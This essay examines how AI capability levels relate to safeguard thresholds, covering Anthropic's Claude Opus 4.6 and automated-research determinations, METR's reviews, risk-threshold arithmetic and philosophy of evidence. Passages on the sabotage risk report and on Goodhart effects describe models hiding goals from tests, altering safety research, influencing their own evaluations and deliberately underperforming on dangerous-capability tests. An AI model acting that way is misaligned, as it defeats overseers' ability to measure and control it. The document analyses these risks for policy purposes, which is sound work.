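More testing can bring the findings closer together. Suppose the testers repeat the four crashed tests, and the model passes one and fails three. Its score is now at most 29, one task short of the level. But Anthropic's rule also required a margin, because someone might later find a way to get better results from the model, and one task is a very small margin. The safeguards might have to stay even though nobody could accurately say that the model had reached the level.

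If a single level both describes a model and activates its safeguards, whoever assigns the level has to choose one rule for unclear cases. Waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while assuming the worst would exaggerate the model's abilities to the public.

The two uses also call for different tests, because a test that is useful for deciding on safeguards can be nearly useless for assigning a level. To rule out a capability, testers can check for one skill it requires. A model without that skill doesn't have the capability, but a model with it may still lack the other skills needed. Anthropic uses a set of creative biology questions partly in this way. It expects that a model that does badly on them could not help develop new biological weapons, but it doesn't know what score would show that a model could.

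### The Claude Opus 4.6 determination

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. At the time, a model crossed it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had set marks on a range of shorter tasks, expecting that a model below them could not do a researcher's whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of the marks. These are some of its results:

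| Task | Mark | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level program run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with experimental supporting software |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Carry out small AI research projects | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90 percent of complex tests | 66 percent |

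A result can leave both questions open, as it did on the research projects. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of the projects could not meet the standard for an entry-level researcher, so a score below 0.60 would have shown that the model had not reached the threshold. A higher score meant only that further investigation was needed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, which did not establish whether it could replace a researcher.

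Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. They judged whether three months of improvements to the software and tools around Opus 4.6 could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

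METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a later report in which Anthropic used the same survey. The least worrying answer staff could give was "Unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 percent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent.

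The follow-up could have biased the results too, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more danger. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, but people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by also questioning some of the 11 people who gave reassuring answers.

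The staff's comments were more informative than the count. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing week-long tasks, revising its plans when it learned something new, and keeping track of large bodies of code. Several still thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and was held back partly by its tools. The result of 427 in the table supports this view, since new supporting software more than doubled the model's best performance.

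Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it placed the model in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear, and it expected that near-future models could well cross it.

This determination is hard to reconcile with the 2024 rule, which required Anthropic to show that the threshold was sufficiently far away. Anthropic had not shown this because it did not know the margin, so the rule should have led it to act as though Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

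In practice, Anthropic came close to doing what crossing the threshold would have required. It already applied the required ASL-3 security to the model. The other requirement was an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level, and on 10 February, soon after the model's release, Anthropic published a report written to meet it. Its doubts about the threshold therefore made little difference to the safeguards.

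### A different question for the risk report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* does not try to settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. It considers whether the model might misuse its access inside an organization in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic makes four main claims:

- Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
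- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason in ways people can't see, and to carry out complex long-term plans, would make it very difficult to do serious harm despite security and monitoring.

Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible." The last two claims still depend on things the model can't do, but these are much more specific than a researcher's job. They are also more relevant to the danger, because a model that is a poor researcher could still be good at hiding a flaw in a program.

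METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage and automated research, but partly for reasons Anthropic had not supplied. On sabotage, METR (2026) considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, METR relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone.

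A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from months of public use. Researchers who only want to describe the model can wait for that evidence. They can also easily correct a rating later, but a company can't undo harm from a release or retrieve stolen weights.

### What version 3 requires

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the 2024 rule. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, no longer commits Anthropic to treating a model as past a threshold whenever the company can't show otherwise. Instead, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Under this wording, a model whose abilities remain unclear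 has not met the threshold.

The threshold for sabotage, by contrast, sets a low standard of proof. A system can meet it if, among other things, it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Doubt about whether a system could do this can therefore count in favor of safeguards. Version 3 has no single rule for unclear cases, so the result depends on how Anthropic worded each threshold.

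The policy still calls for strong arguments, but now mainly about whether a developer has contained the risk, and less about whether a model lacks a capability. Most of these arguments are recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to making one in certain circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. In all circumstances, it promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk."

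GovAI notes that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce an affirmative case like the one it had prepared for Opus 4.6, although its Risk Reports may cover some of the same material. One of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy was that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Milder consequences should make Anthropic more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they also mean that declaring a crossing does less to protect the public.

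For models past the research threshold, version 3 recommends very high standards of evidence in arguments about the dangers of the models themselves, because by then AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results. Anthropic had already seen the beginnings of this problem with Opus 4.6, which its staff, under time pressure, used extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyze the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation, but it did not think this use created a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals.

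### Typical or best performance

A model can also have several accurate scores on the same test. In Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, most general capability scores are averages over several attempts. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic often reports the best result instead. It ran each autonomous research test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. It also tested versions of the model saved at different points in training and included the best scores from any of them in its assessment.

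The difference can be very large. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an average score of 10 percent. Over 30 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The average is more useful to a customer who needs a reliable answer the first time, while the 96 percent figure is more useful for judging the danger from a hacker, who can try 30 times and see which attempt gets in. That figure is less useful for judging the danger from someone making a biological weapon, who might need weeks in a laboratory to check each attempt.

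GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model's supporting software can matter as much as the number of attempts. Astra scored 62.71 percent in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup, which is better for comparing models because it gives them the same conditions. In OpenAI's setup, which preserves more of the model's reasoning, it scored 98.55 percent. That score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable memory.

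If a descriptive scale required 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's level would depend on which software the testers used. The scale's owner could publish both scores and explain the difference, and readers would learn more than from either score alone. A safeguard rule, however, has to produce a decision. If the test measured a dangerous skill, the rule should use the higher score, provided a realistic attacker could get or build similar software.

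A model's best performance has no obvious limit, because testers can always try another tool. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a limit based on what a moderately resourced group could achieve with widely accessible techniques, including in the months after testing if someone stole the model. That limit is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about attackers that a scale for describing what ordinary users can expect would not need.

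### Whether description can avoid value judgments

The case for separate evidence standards assumes that testers can describe a model without deciding how bad a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For instance, people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

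Putting a model at a level means accepting a hypothesis about it. If Rudner is right, even the owner of a purely descriptive scale has to consider what people will do with the rating. Fairly weak evidence might be enough for a magazine's ranking of AI models but not for a decision to let a company remove its safeguards. Lawmakers who attach a duty to an existing level therefore cannot assume that its old standard of proof is still suitable.

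In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a vaccine contains no active polio virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so no single standard of proof for accepting it would suit both decisions.

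On Jeffrey's view, a descriptive AI scale should report probabilities instead of declaring that a model has reached a level. An institute might estimate a 30 percent chance that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. A journalist could reasonably write that the model probably can't, while a regulator could decide that 30 percent is too high to ignore. Neither would need the institute to choose a rule for unclear cases.

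Anthropic's survey could not support this approach, because it put every probability below 50 percent into one category. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff give any percentage. Either change would help, but a precise answer can still be wrong. Experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity made METR skeptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

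Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a certain degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Even if Jeffrey is right, testers still have to decide when they have enough evidence to publish their estimate, and waiting another month could matter if people are already using the model.

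Heather Douglas made a broader objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that value judgments affect scientific work long before anyone calculates a probability, including when scientists choose their methods and classify their data. One of her main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting borderline cases as cancer makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to restrict a harmless chemical. Any probability based on the slides depends on how the pathologists classified them.

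AI testers have borderline cases too. In two parts of the task of speeding up a program, Opus 4.6 used solutions that the instructions disallowed. A tester rating the model as an engineer might count these as failures, because employers need engineers who follow instructions, but a tester trying to rule out a dangerous ability might need to count them as successes, because an attacker would not care about the rules.

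The choice of human comparison group is another example. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in it may use tools, including AI tools. If tools are allowed, the people will probably do better, and the models will rank lower. Comparing models with people who have tools might be right for an employer choosing between a model and a well-equipped worker, but it could be wrong for a regulator worried about giving expert abilities to people who do not have them now.

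Douglas thought such choices require judgments about harm only when a mistake could foreseeably hurt someone. A scale that nobody acts on could therefore avoid those judgments, but investors, customers and lawmakers all pay attention to AI ratings. Whether a scale is purely descriptive depends partly on how people use it, which its owner does not fully control.

Testers can still make their descriptions useful to people with different concerns by publishing the average and the best score, listing the rule-breaking solutions separately and explaining which tools the model had. A regulator who disagrees with their choices can then recalculate the result. But if the testers tried only the standard software, the regulator can't tell from their results what the model would have done with better software.

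## One measurement with separate decision rules

The middle position is to share the measurements but let each body decide how to act on them, as the institute and the regulator did with Larch's 100 tasks.

### Two cutoffs for one probability

Suppose a new model would be at level 4 if it could do an experienced researcher's job, and the best estimate after testing is a 35 percent chance that it can. A research institute announces that a model is at a level once the probability reaches 90 percent, while a safety agency requires a lockdown once it reaches 10 percent.

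| Probability that the model is at level 4 | Institute | Safety agency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No announcement | No lockdown |
| 35 percent | No announcement | Lockdown |
| 95 percent | Announcement | Lockdown |

At a probability of 35 percent, the model goes into lockdown but does not get the label. The two decisions are consistent because each body acted on a probability, as Jeffrey recommended, and neither claimed to know whether the model can do the job. The institute would be wrong only if it presented the missing label as proof that the model was below level 4.

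The cutoffs differ because the two bodies face different costs. A body that wants to keep its expected losses as low as possible should act once the probability passes this point:

cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If failing to lock down a dangerous model is nine times as bad as locking down a harmless one, the agency's cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a false announcement is nine times as bad as a missed one, the institute's cutoff is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. If locking down a harmless model became three times as bad as before, the agency would raise its cutoff to 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent, but the institute would have no reason to change its own.

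The arrangement depends on testers giving an honest estimate. If they report 60 percent instead of 35 "to be safe," they bring the institute closer to a false announcement and hide their caution from everyone else. The agency can instead be as cautious as it likes by lowering its own cutoff.

### When the level leaves out the danger

Suppose two models, Cedar and Rowan, each have a 35 percent chance of being at level 4. Cedar's developer plans to publish the model's weights, while Rowan's plans to keep them private and monitor every user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from models with published weights for a few hundred dollars or less. The agency therefore wants to delay Cedar's release but sees no need to delay Rowan's.

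No cutoff does this. With a cutoff of 35 percent or lower, the agency delays both models, and with a higher one it delays neither. A more complicated formula wouldn't help, because any rule that uses only the probability has to treat the two models alike. Better tests wouldn't help either, just as they wouldn't with Ash and Birch.

The agency can solve the problem by adding the missing fact to its rule. It might use a cutoff of 10 percent for models whose weights will be public and 60 percent for the rest. When the missing fact is a skill, such as Larch's skill at attacks, the agency needs the results of individual tests instead of the level that summarizes them. The two bodies can share measurements only to the extent that those measurements include what each decision depends on.

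### Deriving a cutoff from a limit on harm

The agency also needs a reason for choosing one cutoff over another. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest starting from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues would use the risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do. They would then rely mainly on the capability threshold for decisions about particular models.

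Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a certain biological attack:

1. It estimates that 20 groups a year would use the model to attempt the attack. The model may therefore raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 20,000.
2. Experts judge that a model would help this much once it could find most of the errors in a laboratory plan. That ability becomes the capability threshold.
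3. Testers check new models for the ability, without having to estimate the chance of an attack each time.
4. If safeguards reliably stopped 18 of the 20 groups, the model could give each of the other two ten times as much help without exceeding the limit. The regulator can therefore work out how good the safeguards have to be.

Unlike a scale of human percentiles, the method lets a regulator set the same limit on harm for hacking and for biology, even if the limit corresponds to a 60th-percentile hacker and a 95th-percentile biologist. A fixed limit also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

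One risk estimate can support several rules, too. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

The estimate in the first step is the weak point. Researchers have little data on AI disasters, and the information they need is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that estimates for rare or new catastrophes can produce a clear threshold. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the permitted help per group ranges from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.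 Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety and would rather have "good, not perfect" ones now than wait.

This disagreement is smaller than it seems. Koessler and colleagues, who also distrust current estimates, would treat a risk threshold as one consideration among several. Even a rough estimate shows which assumptions the cutoff depends on, so others can challenge them.

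### General measures as a first filter

Specific tests are expensive, and most models don't need them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, six of which need a lockdown, and testing one model thoroughly costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $500 million. A regulator could test only the 40 models trained with the most computing power for $20 million. If five of the six dangerous models are among those 40, the tests can identify those five and clear the other 35.

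But nobody tests the sixth, and no later step will catch it. The regulator could lower the compute threshold for selection and pay for more tests, or add a second route to testing, such as a report that a small model is unusually good at biology. The EU has a version of the second option, since the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold.

Koessler and colleagues favor compute as a first filter. They would let it trigger closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security, but not decide whether a release may go ahead. Anthropic's former autonomy checkpoint worked similarly. Raman and colleagues found that compute had become the usual first measure by 2025, although no standard method existed for counting it.

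Toh and Jain would use compute as a floor instead. Heavy training would put a system in at least a certain access tier, and other evidence could only move it higher. They assess capability, autonomy, the field in which people will use the system, and its purpose and safety record, then apply the highest tier that any of these indicates. Tests of dangerous capabilities matter most in deciding whether a system belongs in the top tier, which is open only to vetted users. This would catch the sixth model, but only because someone assesses every system on every count, which loses much of the work saved by relying on compute.

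### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the hardest case for keeping general measures out of safeguard decisions, because general progress is part of the trigger. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the cost of employing them.

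The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
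- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9-fold increase in compute. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

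This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor alone helps less than one might expect. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal importance, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labor. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra's rough guess is that AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold for overall progress to have doubled.

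By the same arithmetic, making researchers four times as fast would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of 1.75 times. The gap is large enough to matter near a threshold of 2, and it shows why Anthropic can't rely on its staff's impressions of their own productivity.

A general measure makes more sense here than it would for weapons, because much of the danger comes from the speed of general progress. If AI improves very quickly, all the other threats in Anthropic's policy could develop before anyone is ready for them. But the measure doesn't show why progress is fast. A company that doubled its rate of progress by buying far more chips would not have met the threshold, so Anthropic needs separate evidence about the cause.

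### Measuring the rate of progress

Anthropic's main tool is its internal index of general capability, on which o3 outscored GPT-4.5. The index adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Item response theory, a statistical method also used in educational testing, puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

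Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a bend and one after it, and comparing their slopes. If scores rose 14 points a year before the bend and 28 after it, the slope ratio is 2.

Anthropic introduced this method in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and found an upward bend at that model. It still judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason, which did not depend on the index, was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them.

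The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months of extra progress, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on the slope ratio because the calculation uses only models that advance the frontier. This is sensible for measuring the frontier, but a single outstanding model can change the result a lot.

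The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend on Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI has found a clear acceleration since 2024 in several measures, but warns that it may not extend to work whose quality is hard to check. AI companies can train models most easily on tasks with clear answers, and benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks.

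### The finding of November 2026

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet accelerated its progress by a factor of 2. METR read a private version with more data, used its figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

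METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's progress for itself, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

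That last figure shows that whether progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year and is now 20. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it adds 8 points, and progress without it would be 12. The current rate is twice the old one but 1.67 times what it would be without AI. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, so on this simple reading the threshold would not be met. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, nevertheless concludes from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it.

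Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its planned public share sale. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the declaration rested on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration was about where the company is heading.

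A rule that takes forecasts into account can activate safeguards sooner. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind the improvement is over, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had recognized an acceleration only afterward. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a score. Anthropic did not publish which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

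The finding triggers several plans. Anthropic intends to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and Risk Reports with outside review. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter and include protecting models against theft by the most capable states, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times said the company had activated part of its policy. As of 2 December, Anthropic had not changed the threshold's wording.

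### How consequences change a measure

The main objection to using one measurement for both purposes is that people treat a measurement differently once something depends on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. This can affect how a company reports a result and what it tries to achieve.

Separate decision rules don't stop manipulation aimed at one scale from distorting the other, because both rules use the same tests. If a developer makes its model underperform so that the safety agency's estimate falls from 35 to 8 percent, it avoids the lockdown but also makes the institute's description less accurate. If a company trains its model on the institute's test questions to win a better rating, it also raises the safety agency's estimate and may trigger an unnecessary lockdown. Two independent sets of tests would limit each kind of damage to one scale.

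Anthropic's August report is weak evidence of such an effect. In it, Anthropic described 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2", which was accurate and also kept the company below its threshold. But three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, even though no outsider forced it to and its own latest model was still below it. The mild consequences probably made this easier. The filing may have created pressure in both directions, since investors could see rapid progress as a reason to buy shares, but a company that hides a known risk from them can be sued.

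**Outside testing** is the most direct reply. METR's work let the public learn that "less than 2" meant 1.97. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is itself a safety concern. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment instead of the company's.

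Koessler and colleagues suggest another way to use outsiders, in which a regulator could divide a risk into stages and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the agent, and others the later steps. An assessor who wanted a particular overall estimate would have trouble producing it without knowing the other assessors' estimates.

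Measures that are hard to fake can also help, but failure is easier to fake than success. A working attack on a browser proves that a model can attack browsers, but a failed attempt proves little, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards will prefer failures, so a safety agency needs measures on which a low result is hard to fake. Training compute is one such measure because chips and electricity leave records, whereas a company could worsen its perplexity score on purpose. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and the tests that track danger best are the easiest for a model to fail deliberately.

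Some measures are reliable mainly because no reward or restriction depends on them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It noted that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. If merging ten times as much code activated a lockdown, engineers could stay below the limit by writing more compact programs, and the figure would no longer be much use even for description.

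Using several measures makes manipulation harder, because a company would have to distort all of them consistently. But someone must also choose how to combine them, and that choice can determine whether the threshold is crossed. Suppose three measures of acceleration give 1.4, 1.9 and 2.8, and the threshold is 2. The middle value is below the threshold, but the average, 2.03, and the highest value are above it. If the company chooses how to combine the measures after seeing the results, extra measures give it more room to get the answer it wants. Setting the rule in advance removes that freedom. Toh and Jain, for example, use the highest tier on any count, though this produces more false alarms.

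Lower stakes would also reduce the temptation. Anthropic's policy suggests it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A company with a measured acceleration of 1.97 would then have less to gain from staying below 2, because some safeguards would already apply.

### The four arrangements compared

| Meaning of "one scale" | Definition | Owner | Evidence |
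|---|---|---|---|
| The level activates the duty | One definition has to rank systems both by ability and by danger | One owner controls both, so a new definition of the level also changes the duty | One standard of proof, too strict for safeguards or too loose for description |
| Shared measurement, two rules | The tests are common, but each body chooses which results count and where its cutoff lies | Testers own the tests, and each body owns its rule | One set of results with two standards of proof. Distorted results mislead both bodies |
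| Two scales and a table | Each scale has its own definition, and the table pairs levels with thresholds | Each scale has an owner, and somebody has to keep the table up to date | Proof of the level, plus evidence that the two scales usually line up. Exceptions get the wrong safeguards |
| Independent scales | Two definitions with no link between them | Two owners, each free to change its own scale | Two sets of tests, which cost more but keep pressure on one from distorting the other |
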